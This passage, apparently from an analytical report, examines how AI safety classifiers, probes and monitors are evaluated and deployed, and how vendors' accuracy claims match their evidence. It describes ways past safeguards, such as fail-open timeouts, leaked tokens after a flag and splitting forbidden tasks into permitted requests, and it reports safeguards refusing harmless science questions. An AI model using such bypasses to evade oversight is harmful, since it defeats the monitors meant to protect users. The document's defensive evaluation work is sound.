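The averaging probe failed because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that looks for the highest-scoring tokens is more likely to find a high score by accident in a longer prompt, and one such probe flagged 82.1% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe averages over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well after training only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

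The team chose thresholds that minimized a weighted average of the error rates. A false positive on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on a harmless question about security 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much false alarms annoy users. By this measure, the selected probe had a test error of 2.64%, even though it missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks and 26.3% of attacks spread over several messages.

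To improve on the probe at low cost, the team built a cascade that uses the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade that sent Flash about 8% of cases had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. The team also reports one that had a lower test error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The team also chose the best settings using the test results, which it considers harmless because it varied only one parameter.

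The language model received 8% of the test prompts, but its share of live traffic depends on how many real prompts get a middling score. If the share stayed at 8%, an operator with 10 million prompts would need 800,000 calls to the language model. Anthropic's figure of 5.5% is more useful for planning because it comes from live traffic.

### Two meanings of "production-ready"

Google has put probes based on work by Kramár and colleagues into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The researchers also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite others who argue that doing so may be impossible. "Production-ready" in their title therefore means that the probes take little compute, work on several kinds of traffic they were not trained on, and rarely flag ordinary users, not that they stop determined attackers.

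A probe that catches somewhat more than half of the rewritten attacks is an improvement over running the same model with no check, and that can be reason enough to deploy it. The probe also makes attacks take more effort, and it works alongside Gemini's own safety training.

The argument is weaker when the guard is the reason for releasing the model. Sharma and colleagues say they want safeguards that enable wide deployment of models with advanced scientific capabilities. In that case, the alternative to releasing the model with a guard is to withhold it or limit access to it, so a guard that is merely better than nothing could leave the public worse off. The operator would have to show that the benefits of the release outweigh the harm from attacks that still succeed.

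Anthropic has more evidence for its "production-grade" claim than Google has for its own, including a month of live traffic and tests by paid attackers. But neither paper sets a limit on successful attacks in advance and then shows that the system met it. Each describes a system that improves on its predecessors, and readers have to judge whether it is good enough for a given use.

### Timeouts and cut-off monitors

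During the first round of red-teaming, Anthropic received a report of an apparent universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. These cases would have passed a test of the classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and conclude that operators need to test the whole system.

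A production system also needs a set response for when the classifier is too slow or crashes. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source library from the company Wrynx for running probes on live language models. The operator can set a time limit for a probe and choose whether the system fails open when the limit is reached, meaning the model continues generating without the check, or fails closed, meaning the answer stops. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks.

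Failing open and failing closed both have drawbacks. Suppose the invented filter times out on 1% of messages at random. If it fails open and lets those messages through, its overall detection rate falls only from 90% to 89.1%. If it fails closed, it blocks about 100,000 of 10 million messages, 20 times as many as a false positive rate of 0.05% would. But timeouts may not be random. If one kind of message usually causes them, an attacker who discovers this can almost always get past a filter that fails open.

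How software runs a classifier can matter as much as the classifier's accuracy. After five timeouts or errors in a row, Khatri's library by default logs a warning and stops enforcing the time limit, so a slow probe can then delay every answer. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, waiting for one user's probe delays every request in the same batch. Probes that only observe avoid this delay by working from a queue. By default, the queue holds 32 entries and discards the oldest when full, so these probes miss the most when traffic is heaviest.

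Some failures look like normal operation. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reasoning models as monitors. These models produce hidden reasoning text before they answer, and that text counts towards any output limit. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. The software treated the empty answers as a default score, which hid the failure.

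A test on harmless messages might not reveal that the token limit is too low. With o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an attack added needed a limit of 117 to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80, an operator would see valid scores for most harmless test messages, while the monitor would fail on most of the attacks. The attack prompts were also longer, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from length and how much from harmful content. Either way, the remedy is to treat an empty answer as a failure and count how often it happens.

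### Alarms for a change in traffic

Live traffic changes after launch, and a classifier gives no sign when it starts to make more mistakes. Operators can watch its scores instead, because these need no labels. Leong's alarm works as follows:

1. Record the classifier's scores on a reference sample of normal traffic.
2. Keep the scores of the latest 100 messages.
3. For each possible score *s*, compare the share of recent scores at or below *s* with the same share in the reference sample.
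4. Raise the alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold.

The alarm tracks the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, *D* = max<sub>*s*</sub> |*F*<sub>recent</sub>(*s*) − *F*<sub>reference</sub>(*s*)|. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.3. To set the threshold, Leong ran the alarm on message streams with no shift and chose a level that *D* rarely reached.

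In 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the alarm worked correctly 86.8% of the time. With a window of 100 messages, it took about 40 messages on average to react. These were easy cases, since the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation of a partial change, the new kind of message had to make up 20% of traffic before the alarm detected it at least 80% of the time. A tenfold rise in attacks, from 1 message in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, would be far too small for the alarm to detect.

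Successful attacks are especially hard to detect by monitoring a classifier's scores, because they make harmful messages score like harmless ones. Leong fed 22 attacks that had fooled one classifier into an alarm that monitored the same classifier's scores, and it missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing two classifiers worked better. A second classifier that the attacker had not targeted disagreed strongly with the first on 37 of 49 messages that the first had passed as safe. In a separate test with other models, where the attacker could optimize against both classifiers, 11 of 20 messages got safe scores from both.

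False alarms are the other problem. Leong combined prompts meant to be harmless from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, to imitate the variety of real traffic. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Staff who face that many false alarms may well start to ignore alarms. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample brought the rate down to 2.6%.

That result comes from one small classifier and an artificial mix of 3,768 prompts. The test may also have been too easy, because the classifier had wrongly flagged 62% of the creative writing prompts and Leong removed those before testing the alarm. Operators cannot remove such prompts from live traffic, so they have to set the alarm's threshold, like the classifier's, using their own users' prompts.

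Even a correct alarm shows only that the scores have changed. The classifier may be just as accurate on the new traffic. It may also become less accurate while its scores stay the same, so someone still has to label messages to measure its accuracy.

### Missed cases and appeals

Operators learn about false positives much more easily than about misses. Reviewers look at flagged messages, and wrongly blocked users complain. A harmful message that the filter passes usually produces neither a flag nor a complaint.

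Randomly sampling unflagged traffic would give an unbiased estimate of the misses, but it requires a lot of reading when harmful messages are rare. In the earlier example of 10 million messages, the invented filter missed 100 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages, on average, to find one miss, which would take about 1,650 hours at a minute each.

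Reviewing only the messages that scored just below the threshold finds borderline cases with little effort, but it misses attacks that fooled the classifier completely. In Leong's test, such attacks typically scored about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Operators can also send known harmful messages through the live system and count how many it stops. This would reveal a broken connection or an empty monitor, but it only tests kinds of attack the operator already knows about.

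In many services, contracts or privacy rules forbid anyone from reading the messages. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested whether a second model can estimate a guard model's errors in this situation. The second model takes the message and the guard's decision as input and predicts whether the decision was right. It is trained on public labelled data, so nobody has to read a customer's message.

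The researchers tested the idea on three guard models with 13 datasets, leaving out each dataset in turn. The guards were right on 58% to 69% of inputs on average. For the weakest guard, using the second model's predictions instead of assuming the guard was always right raised accuracy from 58% to 84%. The gains were smaller for the two better guards. A guard that was right 98% of the time would leave even less room for improvement, because the second model's mistakes could easily outnumber the guard's.

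The second model's probabilities were too unreliable to replace a measured error rate. Even in the best case, they differed from the actual share of correct decisions by about 21 percentage points on average, so an operator who averaged them to estimate accuracy in production could be far off. They were more useful for sorting decisions: with the best second model for each guard, an operator could keep the 37.5% to 52.0% of decisions ranked most trustworthy, with a 15% error rate among them, and pass the rest to a stronger check. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking doubtful decisions and advise against using it to estimate a guard's overall accuracy.

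Appeals can provide some of the missing labels, because a user who contests a refusal can agree to let a person read the message. They also give wrongly blocked users a remedy, which a lower average error rate does not. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 10 million messages would produce 5,000 flags. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take about 83 hours, so a person could realistically check every contested refusal. But many people will rephrase the question or leave instead of appealing, so the number of successful appeals is only a lower bound on the number of false positives. Appeals also don't reveal misses, because users don't contest answers they wanted.

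## Matching claims to evidence in safety reports

Many people who rely on a classifier know its test results only from a sentence in an advertisement, a contract or a safety report, and that sentence is often broader than the results justify.

### The strongest claim each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Common overclaim | What would close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
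| Public benchmark | This version, at this threshold, got a stated share of these examples right | It is right that often in use | A labelled sample of the operator's own traffic |
| Reference evaluation | An independent body measured these error rates on data the developer could not see | The body approved the product, or every buyer will get the same rates | A check that the product contains the tested version, and a test on the buyer's inputs |
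| Statistical guarantee | With stated confidence, the error rate is below a limit for inputs from the tested distribution | The error rate will stay below the limit | Fresh labelled samples after launch, and a new certificate when traffic changes |
| Certified robust accuracy | For a stated share of test inputs, the answer is right and no change in a defined set can alter it | Attackers cannot fool the classifier | A wider set of changes, and red-teaming for attacks outside it |
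| Red-teaming | Testers with stated skills, access and time found these ways past the system, or none | No way past it exists | More effort by stronger testers on the released version, which narrows the gap but never closes it |
| Shadow deployment | In a stated period, the classifier would have flagged this share of live traffic at this cost | It catches most of the harmful traffic | Labels for random samples of flagged and unflagged messages |
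| Live monitoring | The scores or flag rate have not changed by more than the alarm can detect | The classifier is still as accurate as at launch | Regular labelling of a random sample |
| Official approval | An authority found that the product met listed requirements for a stated use | It is accurate wherever anyone uses it | Published error rates and a local test |

Most of these overclaims start from a correct number but leave out a condition, such as the source of the test data or how much time the testers had. Readers can also misread a correct number. The Home Office's figure of over 99% for police face searches is a detection rate, and anyone who takes it for accuracy overlooks the false positives.

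Several kinds of evidence together are stronger than one, provided they concern the same system. In Anthropic's first study of Constitutional Classifiers, the 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the low refusal rate came from different systems, so a sentence that combined them would describe a classifier that nobody has tested.

### Workado's 98.3% accuracy claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector that highlights sentences likely to be AI-generated. It advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other sources, and claimed to have trained it on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

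The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated where the figure came from. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it as RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half generated by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from other AI programs.

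The students then tested the model on texts that were not in its training data, and published the results for academic text, other text and a mixture of the two. The complaint cites three of their figures:

| Result | Measure | Texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98.3% | Accuracy | Academic |
| 74.5% (the best result) | Accuracy | Non-academic, by people and AI |
| 53.2% | Detection rate | Non-academic, by AI only |

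Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text, but advertised its result on academic text. Less favorable results were available online while it did so. Workado ran no tests of its own on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

The FTC itself mixed up two figures. Its April 2025 press release cites the complaint for an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content. In the complaint, the best accuracy on such content is 74.5%, and 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model recognized. The release also quotes an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

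A coin flip would flag half of the AI-written texts, but also half of the human-written ones. Suppose the students' non-academic test contained equal numbers of each, and the 53.2% detection rate and 74.5% accuracy both came from that test. The model must then have passed 95.8% of the human-written texts, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. Its false positive rate would be about 4%, and about 93% of its flags would be correct, compared with 50% for the coin flip. The model would still miss almost half of the AI-written texts.

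The distinction matters because different errors harm different users. A marketer who wants to know whether readers will notice AI-written copy needs a high detection rate, while a student whose teacher uses the detector needs a low false positive rate. The complaint mentions false accusations of cheating as a possible consequence of such tools, but does not give this detector's false positive rate. The FTC's case does not depend on the mix-up, since 74.5% is also far below 98.3%.

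### "Competent and reliable evidence"

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order, issued on 21 August 2025, bars it from making claims about how well its AI detectors work that are misleading or not supported by "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines such evidence as tests or other evidence that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable.

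Three further conditions make the standard stricter. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. Workado must have that evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim, so an old test can stop being good enough. And the evidence must still support the claim when weighed against everything else that is known. A company that cited the 98.3% while ignoring the 74.5% would fail this condition even if the academic test was flawless.

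The order sets no minimum score or sample size. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), wrote that the standards for evidence about AI performance were still developing and would probably require information about both testing and training. The order's reference to accepted professional methods leaves much undecided for guard models, because developers label harm in different ways and test on different data.

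Customers also get less information than under the original proposal. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to publish a statement of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to such a provision by title but does not contain it. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. The order requires Workado to keep its evidence for the FTC to inspect but gives customers no right to see it.

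### IntelliVision's claims and its NIST results

Workado had not tested its product on the relevant text. IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells face recognition software for home security systems, had entered NIST's independent tests in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and still made claims that the results contradicted. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* (2024) sets out the differences:

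| IntelliVision's claim | Evidence in the complaint |
| --- | --- |
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | By false non-match rate, its algorithms were outside NIST's top 100 in December 2023 |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | In NIST's results, its error rates differed by sex and region of birth |
| Training on millions of faces | It used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them |
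| No photo or video can fool the system | Its tests were insufficient for so broad a claim, and did not compare demographic groups |

Ranking outside the top 100 disproves a claim to be among the best, but it does not show that the software was inaccurate. When many developers compete, the hundredth-ranked algorithm may still make few errors, and the FTC's complaint gives no error rates for IntelliVision. Rankings also vary by task. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that a search algorithm the company submitted in 2022 ranked 74th in one category and 95th in another.

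Quartz found another claim, of accuracy "as high as +99%", on a company fact sheet. A single favourable test could make that true. A buyer can't tell from it what accuracy to expect, or how many strangers the system would let into a house at the same threshold.

"Zero bias" is harder to judge because people disagree about what bias means. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, argued that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition. Other definitions might consider the developer's intentions, or how carefully it tried to avoid disparities in training. He supported the charge anyway because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it. He reasoned that, under policies the FTC adopted in 1984, a seller who leaves a word ambiguous must be able to support every reasonable interpretation. One reasonable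 interpretation of "zero bias" is equal error rates for all groups, and IntelliVision's were not equal.

The same reasoning is useful for safety reports, whatever their legal status. A developer who calls a guard model "robust" may mean that it handles spelling mistakes, that it blocks a fixed set of old jailbreaks, or that paid attackers failed to beat it. If the developer does not specify which, readers should ask for evidence of all three.

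No finite test can establish a claim of "zero." Even after 1,000 error-free trials for each group, one group could have a true error rate several times as high as another's.

### Safety classifiers in 2026 system cards

AI developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. The card describes the model and reports tests of its abilities and safeguards. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 contain many careful statements about uncertainty, but they report the models' behaviour more precisely than the performance of the classifiers used with them.

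Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which has classifiers that block help with cyberattacks. Their main result is "overall recall", the detection rate for all harmful categories combined. According to the text, the classifiers "fully saturate this evaluation", meaning they score at or near the maximum. The text does not give the number of examples, their source or the threshold. Catching all of 3,000 random examples would be much stronger evidence than catching all of 30, and readers cannot tell which is closer to the test Anthropic ran.

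The card is more specific about false positives. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counted how often each model's safeguards would block them. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than its predecessor, Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. This comparison is useful to people who do defensive security work, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate for users in general.

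Another test used traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged as attempts to find software vulnerabilities, so the sample excluded any harmful exchanges the probes missed. The safeguards may block a larger share of harmful exchanges in the sample than in all traffic, especially if they tend to miss the same exchanges as the probes.

The card's best reporting is on attacks by outside testers. Trajectory Labs tested the safeguards for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic explains that one was permitted use, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests that its policy allows. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got useful answers to 2 of 100 dual-use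 questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

These details let readers judge the evidence for themselves. If every hour had the same chance of success, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about one per 25 hours. Gray Swan's result of 0 out of 100 is consistent with a success rate of up to 3% for similar questions and the same attacker.

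OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test data for its misuse monitor, which screens conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The examples came from production traffic, OpenAI's own investigations and synthetic conversations, and subject experts and employees validated them. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult. The text does not give the number of examples or the monitor's threshold. It describes the performance of the monitor's reasoning model only as comparable to that of GPT-5.5.

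The card also includes an outside test of both kinds of error by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. With its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. In its overview, OpenAI claims an improvement on both errors for difficult requests from production and red-teaming. A biologist who relied on that summary might not expect the model to refuse more harmless questions. SecureBio tested the model and classifiers together, so the result does not show how much the classifiers contributed.

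| Information in the card's text | Anthropic, cyber classifiers | OpenAI, misuse monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of harmful examples | Not given for overall recall | Production traffic, investigations and synthetic data |
| Number of examples | Not given for overall recall | Not given |
| Threshold | Not given | Not given |
| False positives | Compared with other models on defensive work | 4.7% of harmless biology requests, in SecureBio's test of the whole system |
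| Outside red-teaming | Named teams, with requests and some hours | Four private organisations, with no hours |
| Limits | Not perfectly robust, and still blocks some harmless work | Some jailbreaks probably exist for any such model |

Like Anthropic's card, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on how much its misuse safeguards cover and how well they resist attack. This helpfully separates results on fixed examples from results against attackers who adapt.

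Readers can also misapply a precise number if they overlook which system it describes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to single harmful requests in seven languages 94.67% of the time, plus or minus 0.73 points. The figure was 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. According to the card, these tests ran without the additional production safeguards, so neither percentage measures the classifiers. OpenAI also runs many of its tests on the model alone. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests with the biological filters off, so that the testers could explore what the model knew. Those results are evidence only about the danger the filters have to contain.

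Safeguards can drastically change a benchmark result. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests that triggered its safeguards. If each blocked question counted as wrong and the blocked questions were no harder than the others, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions. A scientist could not have predicted this from a low block rate on everyday traffic.

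### Three claims rewritten

A supportable version of a claim names the test and includes the least flattering relevant result:

| Published claim | Supportable version |
| --- | --- |
| Workado: the detector has "98.3% accuracy" | In its developers' tests, the model classified 98.3% of academic texts correctly. On other texts, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognized 53.2% of those written by AI. We have not tested it on marketing copy. |
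| IntelliVision: "Zero gender or racial bias" | In NIST's tests, our algorithm's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The table below gives both error rates for each group at our recommended threshold. |
| Anthropic: jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible" | In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, one outside team found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, it obtained a working exploit by splitting up the task and using a weaker model for the critical steps. |

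Anthropic's claim is much milder than the other two, and the card gives the details and results from other tests a few pages later. But "extremely difficult" is not a measurement, and some readers will take it to mean months of work by experts, which 74 hours of testing cannot support. Readers of the rewritten version can judge the difficulty for themselves.

One of OpenAI's published claims about an earlier model needs little rewriting. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, based on conversations people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking and without counting other safeguards. That means about one output in 2,100 would be a violation. The claim specifies the traffic, the policy and the system, so readers can consider whether people will use the new model in the same way. It would be better with a margin of error, because four decimal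 places suggest too much certainty for an estimate based on another model's traffic.

### What a reader needs to check a claim

The Workado order requires the company to keep records of its test protocol, the reasons for the chosen metrics, the sources and class distribution of the data, the steps taken to keep training data out of the test, and the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices. Workado must also document why the test data suit the expected use. It must keep any evidence that contradicts a claim, including customer complaints, for five years after it last makes the claim.

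A public report can be much shorter than these records. To let a reader check a claim about a classifier, it needs:

- the version, threshold and date of the test, and which other safeguards were on
- where the examples came from, who or what labelled them, and under which rules
- all four counts of the confusion matrix
- how the developer checked for overlap with the training data
- how the test data differ from the expected traffic, including how common harmful inputs are in each
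- how many versions and thresholds the developer tried on the same test data
- results for the groups of users or kinds of input most likely to differ
- for red-teaming, the testers' hours, requests, access and rewards, the definition of success, and any successful attacks
- the limit that the developer set before the test, if there was one.

The four counts are the most useful figures to report, because readers can use them to calculate the error rates, their upper bounds and the precision at any prevalence. Percentages with a margin of error are less useful. If Anthropic's margins for Fable 5.1 are 95% intervals for independent prompts, the 94.67% result would be based on about 3,600 prompts and the 99.53% result on about 28,000. The tests may have used different numbers of runs, or the intervals may allow for related prompts, but readers cannot tell from the percentages.

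The date of a test matters because a developer can change a classifier without changing the model's name. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outsider's test that counts how many harmless exam questions the safeguards block, therefore warns that its rates are a snapshot. A public record of changes also helps. OpenAI's card begins with a dated log, which shows, for example, that OpenAI corrected some health results on 22 September after finding a configuration error.

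### Objections to fuller reporting

Attackers could use published detection rates for each category to find the subject the filter covers worst, and could use published examples of missed messages as templates. OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report for this reason. It has also shown its detailed biological threat scenarios to selected outside experts but not to the public.

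The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold particular facts, but not sample sizes or overall false positive rates. Anyone with an account can estimate a false positive rate by sending harmless questions. Anthropic's card already outlines how testers divided a forbidden task into permitted ones, which is more useful to an attacker than the number of test examples. The company's research papers on Constitutional Classifiers also give refusal rates, query counts and numbers of serious failures. If a figure is sensitive, an independent reviewer can examine it and report publicly whether it supports the claim. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, so they need to know what the developer let the reviewer see.

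Long lists of caveats bury the message, particularly if the same general warning appears beside every result. "Results may vary" is true of every classifier, so it doesn't help readers choose one. OpenAI's warnings are better because they indicate whether error rates should be higher or lower in ordinary use. It built several tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so ordinary error rates should be lower.

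A claim can often include the conditions under which it holds. "98.3% accurate on research abstracts and 74.5% on other text" is only eight words longer than "98.3% accurate", and a customer who reads nothing else will still learn the most important fact. The confusion matrix and test protocol can go in an appendix for the few readers who want to check them. Some messages will be less impressive, but in Workado's case the evidence did not support the impressive part.

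Small developers fairly complain that they cannot test on live traffic, since someone who publishes a model for download may never see a real input. They can still report results separately for each data source and leave claims about live performance to the operators, who have the traffic. The Norwegian students did roughly this when they published their poor results on non-academic text along with the good ones and put "academic" in the model's name.

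A seller who wants to claim more can often learn a lot from a small test. About 300 independent harmless messages from a prospective customer, with no false alarms, would show a false positive rate below 1% for messages like them. Workado could probably have found that the 98.3% did not apply by testing twenty pieces of AI-written marketing copy. A detector that recognizes 53.2% of AI-written texts will miss at least five out of twenty about 99% of the time, while one that recognizes 98% will almost never miss that many.
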